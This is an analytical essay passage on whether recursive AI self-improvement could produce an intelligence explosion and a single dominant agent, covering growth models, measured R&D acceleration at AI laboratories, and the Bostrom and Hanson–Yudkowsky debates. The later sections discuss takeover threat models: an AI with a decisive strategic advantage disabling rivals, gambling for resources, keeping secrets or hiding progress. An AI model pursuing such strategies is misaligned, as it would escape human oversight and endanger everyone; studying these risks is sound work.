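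Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how this might work. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling made the next only about 14% harder. The number of human researchers did not double every two years, but if AI systems running on these chips had done the research, each doubling could also have doubled the research effort. The time per doubling would then have fallen from 24 months to about 14 and then to 8. Even if duplicated work meant that twice as many researchers did only 41% more useful work, the intervals would have shortened to about 19 months and then 16.

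This calculation leaves out chip factories, which take years to build, and the physical limits that make future doublings harder than past ones. It is still a serious problem for Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's numerical example. The example assumed that constant effort had been enough to keep doubling a system's power, and Thorstad is right that effort was not constant. But effort rose only 18-fold while the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold, so correcting the mistake would slow Bostrom's curve without making it level off.

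Much therefore depends on whether more computing power means more research. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defend the possibility of rapid growth. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, a commenter objected that language models need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy. The commenter added that copies of one AI would share blind spots, while science advances through disagreement between people with different backgrounds. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can work on many tasks at once and can retrain. He also argued that a company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less able ones, whereas a copy is as good as the original.

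The commenter is probably right that returns to copying would diminish. But the acceleration in the chip example would stop only if doubling the number of researchers added less than about 14% to useful effort. Thorstad's argument would be stronger if each doubling of computing power added only a fixed amount of research ability, because the rising difficulty would then eventually outgrow that ability.

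### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The third reason is bottlenecks, such as experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. If an AI can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process will never run more than ten times as fast. Improving hardware also requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight.

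Ord reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the generation time, the time an improvement takes to feed back into the next one. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they probably run out of gains quickly unless the model also changes. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades.

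Growth can still be fast when a minimum generation time prevents it from becoming infinite. If each new system took a month to build and was twice as capable as the last, capability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord expects growth to speed up while the loops get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until it nears a ceiling. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, which Thorstad's nine-tenths example would nearly allow, would bring a decade of progress each year. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong against a takeoff in hours but much weaker against one that takes a few years.

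Physical constraints are the fourth reason. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Hardware growth must eventually stop, and software can only make up for so much. But a limit could exist and still be far off. Ord lists several limits that an AI might reach, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the limits of available training data. An AI might stall at the first of these while not far above human ability, or pass several of them. Physical limits threaten premise 2 only if one is close, and Thorstad's examples are better evidence of a close limit for current chips than for AI as a whole.

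### Is there one quantity that grows?

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

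Ord responds to the chess and Go examples by noting that Elo, the usual rating scale, is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one, and a player 800 points above has odds of a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every ten years is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Walsh had used the same ambiguity to argue against an intelligence explosion. Ord's point doesn't necessarily apply to weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, but it shows that a straight line on a chart doesn't by itself prove that returns are diminishing.

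Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000, its number of tasks per failure grows tenfold each time, while its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.99%. If it stopped failing altogether, the number of tasks per failure would be infinite, but the system would only be reliable at those tasks and might still be unable to learn a new one.

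The deeper problem is that people don't agree on what to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, which a list of test scores may not capture. Yampolskiy notes that a new version of a general-purpose system may be better in one area and worse in another, which makes it unclear whether the system has improved. Premise 2 can still hold without a single scale of intelligence if it refers only to research ability, as in Chalmers's restated argument.

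Critics also argue that much of what people call intelligence lies in tools, institutions and the wider economy. Someone with Turing's brain who grew up alone on an island would not have designed a computer. AI systems also depend on their surroundings, and the same model can do far more with a good "harness", which is Chen and colleagues' term for everything that turns a model into an agent, including its instructions, memory and tools. An AI that can rewrite its harness still can't redesign the firms that make its chips or the power stations that supply them. If this view is right, rapid progress would involve many organisations improving together, as in Hanson's picture of AI growth, and a lone program would soon run out of things it could improve by itself.

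The objection is weaker for an AI that runs a large laboratory, because such an AI could buy tools, set up its own division of labour and learn from what others publish. It would still depend on suppliers, at least at first.

### Slower growth and the dominant agent

An agent with no ability to improve itself couldn't become dominant through premise 2. If it became dominant in some other way, it could still direct its own development to a limited extent, for instance by giving up an ability or choosing to grow more slowly. Benthall's argument and the results on model collapse, however, allow improvement with outside hardware, data and checks. A dominant agent would have better access to all three than anyone else, so these limits would matter most while an agent was still trying to become dominant.

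The objections to explosive speed apply mainly to premise 3, that speed could give one AI a lasting lead. Thorstad argues that if superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have more time to compete and people have more time to react, so anyone who expects a singleton needs further arguments. But even a constant speed-up would make a short lead more valuable. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. That lead might decide a conflict, but a rival with the same speed-up would reach the leader's present position in three months.

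Several defenders of rapid growth have settled on a more moderate claim. *Rebooting the Singularity* argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring dangerous changes. Moderate growth could still produce a dominant agent if the leader kept its discoveries secret, bought up scarce chips or stopped its rivals by force. If rivals could copy the leader's methods or suppliers could cut it off, the same growth might leave several powerful AI systems competing.

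## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI systems now help build their successors, so researchers can use measurements to test part of the dispute over premise 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is clearly a case of AI improving AI, but it is harder to tell whether such gains build on one another or are one-off savings.

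### When gains build on one another

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a condition that separates the two possibilities. It compares three quantities:

- *a*, the recursive gain, is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if a laboratory could use all of it.
- *χ*, the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives checking, testing and integration into the next system.
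- *σ*, the hardening of the frontier, is how much the same improvement reduces the productivity of further research by using up easier ideas.

The "recursive reproduction number" is then

R = *χa* / *σ*.

R works much like the neutron count in Yudkowsky's reactor. If R is above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

Suppose a new model is 10% better at research tasks, and a laboratory that could use it fully would become 8% more productive. The laboratory gets only half of that benefit because its researchers must check the model's work and wait for free computers to run experiments. Meanwhile, the easiest ideas have already been found, which makes further research 5% less productive. R is therefore 0.5 × 8 / 5, or 0.8.

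Suppose a lucky discovery puts the laboratory 10 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If research is fast compared with the time it takes to build a new model, this lead shrinks to about 8 points after one development cycle, 6.4 after two and 1 after ten. If the laboratory speeds up its checking so that three-quarters of the benefit survives, R rises to 1.2, and the lead instead grows to 12 points after one cycle, 14.4 after two and about 62 after ten. The AI is no more capable in the second case than in the first, which is why Burtsev argues that self-amplification need not begin at any particular level of intelligence.

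If we ignore the delay between one model and the next, R above 1 is equivalent to an exponent *r* above 1 in the earlier growth equation. The delay makes the change hard to notice. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers the laboratory employs.

Fast progress alone doesn't show that R is above 1, because the formula for R doesn't include the amount of money, staff or computing power. In Burtsev's basic model, adding more of these inputs speeds everything up, including the exhaustion of easy ideas. A rich laboratory with R at 0.8 could improve ten times as fast as a poor one with R at 1.2.

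Self-amplification can also end. In one version of the model, research gets steadily harder as a method approaches its limit, and *σ* doubles by the halfway point. If *χa* stayed constant, a laboratory's R would fall from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. A new architecture could then move the limit further away.

An industry can cross the threshold even if no laboratory in it does so on its own. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through published papers or shared tools. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, though each would have only 0.7 without the other.

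To estimate R, researchers would need to track both the feedback and the rising difficulty over several development cycles, and test scores don't measure either. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes to an AI system. They point out that a system may keep producing better agents even if its improver never changes. For example, three versions of a coding agent might score 50%, 60% and 70% because engineers ran the same training method for longer each time. For a more direct test, researchers could have each version improve the same old model on the same budget. If later versions got better results, that would show that their ability to improve AI was growing, but not whether it was growing faster than the difficulty of current research.

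### Can more thinking replace more computers?

One reason gains get lost is that researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for computers. AI research uses both thinking and computing power for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how serious this problem is by asking how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

A haulage firm with ten lorries gains little from a hundredth driver, because lorries and drivers are complements. Other inputs, such as road and rail transport between two cities, are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if AI multiplied the supply of labour while computing power stayed fixed, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

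| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing. Software alone could then cause an intelligence explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible provided the returns to research are high enough.

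Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices. If laboratories buy far more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably substitutes. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database and computing prices from the rental market for AI chips. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. Their only source for how laboratories split computing power between research and training was one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

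They then estimated the elasticity in two ways. The first used raw computing power and gave 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices was associated with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. The second assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models, and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

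The results differ because chips became cheaper while the leading models grew. If the price of computing halves but the best models need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. This makes computing look like a substitute for researchers' labor when it is measured as raw computing power, whose price was falling, but like a complement when it is measured in large experiments, whose price was rising faster than wages.

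Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first approach were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second depends more heavily on the assumed one-third ratio, which implies that the number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run never changed. That makes it hard to learn from the data how laboratories trade off researchers against experiments.

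Smaller experiments could ease the bottleneck. If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand with the computing power that one needs now. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from small experiments as fixed, but a better AI researcher might improve it. Their data also end before AI did much research, so their estimates describe how human researchers used computers.

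### What Google and OpenAI have reported

The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports the figures behind this finding. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

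AI can write most of the code while people take part in most of the changes, because a person may direct a change without typing it. Neither figure measures speed, since directing a change could take a minute or a day. The index's steady rise is better evidence about speed, because if AI had greatly shortened the whole process, capability should have risen faster unless something else was slowing it down.

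On 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help a lot with this work without shortening the whole process, for instance if the slowest step still took just as long. The laboratory's situation may also have changed since the October report. But an index tracked over time is stronger evidence than a general remark in an interview, at least for the period it covers.

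Google and OpenAI have released data on the tasks that AI completes in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with forecasts of AI's "task horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this horizon on benchmark tasks. Naam extended METR's measure using models' general capability scores and found that the resulting horizon at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

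Naam argues that real research is messier than benchmark tasks. This counts against forecasts that assume AI can handle office tasks as long as the ones it completes on benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up in research, because a laboratory might gain a great deal from thousands of AI agents that each work reliably for an hour. People would still have to divide up the work and combine the results, which could become the bottleneck.

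### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic has reported larger effects. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Chen and colleagues cite the same essay as reporting that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic adds that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without help. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress, because some of the extra code may be trivial, and more code could leave progress unchanged if every project were waiting for the same computers.

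Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

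METR also carried out its own study, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training runs, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

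The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
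| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The figure across all developers was lower, which METR said might be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

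METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the guess and the main estimate are both right, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The public can examine only part of the evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The study deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, because outsiders with unusual access reached the conclusion and disclosed the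 redactions. But the public cannot check the crucial inference that AI is the main reason progress is faster.

That step matters because Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend result of its own to computing power and investment. The two companies may really differ, since one may use AI more effectively or have more spare computing power for its AI researchers. They may also have measured different things. Neither company has run the experiment that would settle the matter, in which some teams work without AI for several months on comparable projects, and companies in a race are unlikely to volunteer for it.

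Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled rate does not show that R is above 1. A tool that doubled every researcher's output once and then never improved could also double progress for a time. If staff and computing power stayed constant and capability kept growing at a steady rate, R would be 1, because feedback would exactly offset the rising difficulty. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing, so its rate could stay doubled even if R were below 1.

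### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work.

First, capability depends on both training computation and how well algorithms use it. If algorithms used to supply half of each year's progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the rate of algorithmic progress must triple for the overall rate to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

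Second, better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and have an elasticity of 1. Research effort then grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in research effort requires four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra estimates that AI currently speeds up each researcher perhaps ten times, as if they had ten days for every day in the outside world. This is more valuable than having ten colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times. The similarity of the two figures is not strong confirmation, because people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

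The second step depends on the elasticity, which Whitfill and Wu could not estimate reliably. With an elasticity of 2, tripling research effort would take about six times the labour instead of nine. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be impossible without more computing power, since even unlimited labour would only double effort. If AI labour has tripled algorithmic progress at Anthropic, the pessimistic estimate of compute bottlenecks is probably wrong for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly reports METR's conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A bottleneck could still appear later, because as labour keeps growing, it needs more experiments to keep it busy.

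Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

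### The public trend

Benchmarks of public models provide a check that does not depend on redacted evidence. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated in a September 2026 data analysis that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Six days later, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

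Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. The cause is still unclear, because both may have trained on more computers, hired more people or found a useful method without much help from AI. Companies may also have become better at training for the kinds of question that benchmarks contain.

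Release dates can also distort the apparent trend. If two companies finish large projects in the same month, the record jumps, and the line through the most recent points looks steeper than the underlying trend. A spring with few releases would make November 2026 look like an early arrival. Release timing would be a less likely explanation for several more records above the trend, though extra computing power could still be responsible.

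In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. When models solve nearly every task in a test, further gains no longer show up in the score. Longer and harder tasks avoid this problem, but evaluators need more time and money to create them and to time people doing them.

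### Forecasts in late 2026

Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Mowshowitz also describes a naive extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and says METR's report led many people to shorten their forecasts. Both extrapolations rely heavily on one year of data from one laboratory. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into bottlenecks.

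Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself and produces superintelligence by the end of 2027. Naam thinks reality is far behind the same scenario, whose task horizon is 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. They can both be right, because Mowshowitz compares how fast a laboratory's models improve and Naam compares how much work an AI can finish on its own. The scenario's later stages need both rapid improvement and long independent work, because if an AI can't complete long projects alone, people have to stay involved and their speed limits the whole process.

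In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

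Mathematics is good evidence that AI can do original and difficult thinking, but weaker evidence about the speed of AI research. Unlike a proof, a new training method may need weeks on scarce chips before anyone knows whether it works. Choosing which experiments to run is also the part of the job that, according to Anthropic's essay, AI was still doing least well. Patel's forecast therefore depends on AI learning to choose experiments well, or on small experiments being informative enough that poor choices waste little chip time.

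The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. A 20% chance within about two years is still high for an event that would support premise 2 so strongly. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns to research could be high enough for explosive growth, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

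The short-term forecasts will be easy to test in late 2027. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate then, and staff and computing power have grown much as before, the acceleration will not have compounded as the naive extrapolation requires. If the rate has risen to four or five times the old one without a matching increase in computing power, it will be much harder to argue that AI research is near a bottleneck.

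## Could one agent leave every competitor behind?

Even if the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic compounds until a laboratory's models improve more in a month than they used to in a year, the laboratory's rivals might speed up as well. In that case, Premise 3 of the joined argument, that speed could give one AI a lasting lead, could be false.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, the United States and the Soviet Union were between 1 and 60 months apart. A takeoff lasting days would therefore almost certainly finish before a rival's began, and one lasting months or years might, but one lasting decades would give several projects time to go through it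 together.

Bostrom gives an example of how a moderate takeoff could still produce a single winner. A project takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. Its nearest rival is six months behind, so the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and time to disable the rival project.

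Followers can narrow such a lead by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its code. But a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. A leader that is itself an AI might also keep secrets better than a company, because rivals would have nobody to bribe or recruit if its parts had no interests of their own.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. In 1946 the government instead proposed putting uranium under an international agency, but Stalin refused. Commenters on Grace's guide to the chapter disagreed about whether the American advantage was decisive. One thought a few bombs, followed quickly by more, could have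 given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Bostrom lists several reasons people in such a position hold back. Few would risk everything for a small chance of ten times as much. Some refuse to break moral rules whatever the gain, and most are unsure how a war would end. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If 60 of 100 people seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25.

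An AI might have none of these restraints. A single unified agent has no fellow conspirators, and its goals might make it worthwhile to gamble for ten times the resources. Some possible AIs fit this description, but that doesn't mean developers will build one. An AI that had learned to respect certain rules might have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it.

### What a three-month lead is worth

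A given lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when both projects are growing faster. If capability doubles every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). Capability can be any quantity that grows, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
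| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

These ratios stay constant over time. If both projects keep doubling every month, the leader will still be 8 times ahead next year and the year after. The ratio increases only while the leader is growing faster than the follower at the same moment.

The size of the lead therefore depends on what causes growth to speed up. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart and both double their capability yearly, so the leader is 1.2 times ahead. If a new chip reaches both on the same day and each starts to double monthly, the leader stays 1.2 times ahead, and the follower needs only about a week to reach the level the leader had when the chip arrived. But if a laboratory starts to double monthly only when its own AI passes some threshold, the leader passes it three months before the follower and is 8 times ahead by the time the follower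 does.

Growth faster than exponential has a similar effect without a threshold, because the more capable project also grows at a higher proportional rate. The table applies the earlier growth equation to two projects that start three months apart, with the same initial pace of 0.5 a year. Years are counted from the leader's start.

| Returns exponent *r* | Leader's advantage after 1 year | After 3 years | After 3.75 years |
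|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 times | 1.08 times | 1.07 times |
| 1 | 1.13 times | 1.13 times | 1.13 times |
| 1.5 | 1.17 times | 1.56 times | 4 times |

When *r* is 1.5, two projects that look almost equal after a year are far apart less than three years later. A close race today is therefore weak evidence that it will stay close. When *r* is 0.5, the follower slowly catches up even if it never copies anything.

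The research advantage in the table is also different from power. *Superintelligence* compares a future machine's superiority over people to a person's over a mouse. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, asks whether the machine's superiority might be more like an elephant's over a mouse. Before humans appeared, brains grew a great deal without giving any species control of the planet, so an AI 8 times as good at research might not be 8 times as good at getting what it wants.

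### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether innovations spread

The two-laboratory example leaves out trade, theft and imitation. These were central to the 2008 online debate, later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

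Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. A company that shuts itself off loses access to those insights. Competitors also stay more evenly matched when they share standards, see one another's work or buy inputs from one another. A haulage firm with a much better engine still needs tyres, fuel and roads, so its suppliers gain when it does. Hanson thought that insights and gains had come to spread more widely over time. The ancestors of present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, whereas the first farmers and industrialists left many more competitors in place.

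Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on the technology, and described three cases:

- On smooth ground, nobody dominates even if nobody shares.
- On steep ground, a project that hoards its discoveries pulls ahead as its gains compound, but sharing prevents this.
- On ground with cliffs, one further discovery gives its finder the option of taking over, however much everyone shared before.

Yudkowsky thought one AI could suddenly pull far ahead of its competitors. He argued that Engelbart's tools only slightly improved the people who did most of the thinking, while an AI's gains would directly improve the AI itself. AIs built to different designs would also find it hard to exchange improvements, and in 2008 AI programs shared very little of what they had learned. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to trade with them if it could take everything.

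In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a one-day lead is enough to leave every competitor behind. Researchers who ran on chips at 100,000 times human speed would do more than 11 years of thinking in an hour. The example assumes advanced nanotechnology already exists, so the researchers can rebuild their own hardware within hours. Without it, both they and their rivals would have to wait for chip factories.

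Hanson was not persuaded that AI differed in kind from earlier inventions. He argued that any large technology lets somebody win a great deal, and that people who expect a fight to the finish may cause one by ceasing to share and trade. Yudkowsky accepted that this belief could be self-fulfilling if the advantages of leading rose steeply, but not if they jumped abruptly, because the jump would exist whatever anyone believed.

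Later developments favour Hanson on sharing. Anyone can now download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned parameters, and get the result of an expensive training run without repeating it. Companies can still prevent this copying by keeping their best models secret. On the size of discoveries, Hanson thinks most innovation consists of many small gains and that, judging by citations, no academic field advances mainly in large jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too late. That doesn't refute his claim about small gains, because they could also arrive very quickly.

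Christiano, writing as a guest in Grace's guide, estimated that a small team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A 1,000-fold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A laboratory spending $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same level, so the growth of AI budgets has made Christiano's condition easier to meet.

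A commenter objected that a project could target the world's armies instead of its whole economy, or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that a very successful firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. *Superintelligence* gives this answer some support, since Bostrom expects governments to nationalise projects they believe are close to a takeoff, and to steal or destroy foreign ones if they can. A leading project would therefore have to hide its progress or win the support of a state.

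Size could also slow a leader down. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Hanson's later argument that a dominant AI would have to manage "its now-enormous internal coordination problems". Bostrom's perfectly loyal parts would remove one source of these problems, the conflict between what employees and their employer want, but they could still lack information, duplicate work or wait for one another.

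### How close the leading developers were in late 2026

No company had a clear public lead at the end of 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before those models appeared, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, or about seven weeks of progress at the trend of 14 points a year. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead.

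The companies have also produced similar discoveries at almost the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. In early December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

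Release dates are imperfect evidence, because a company could finish a proof in August and publish it in November when it hears that a rival is about to publish. The cryptography result is better evidence about hidden leads because it concerns models that neither company had released. It suggests that the two companies were fairly close in private as well as in public, but it can't exclude a gap of several months, which would be large at monthly doubling.

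Open-weight models show how quickly others can follow. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

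| Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
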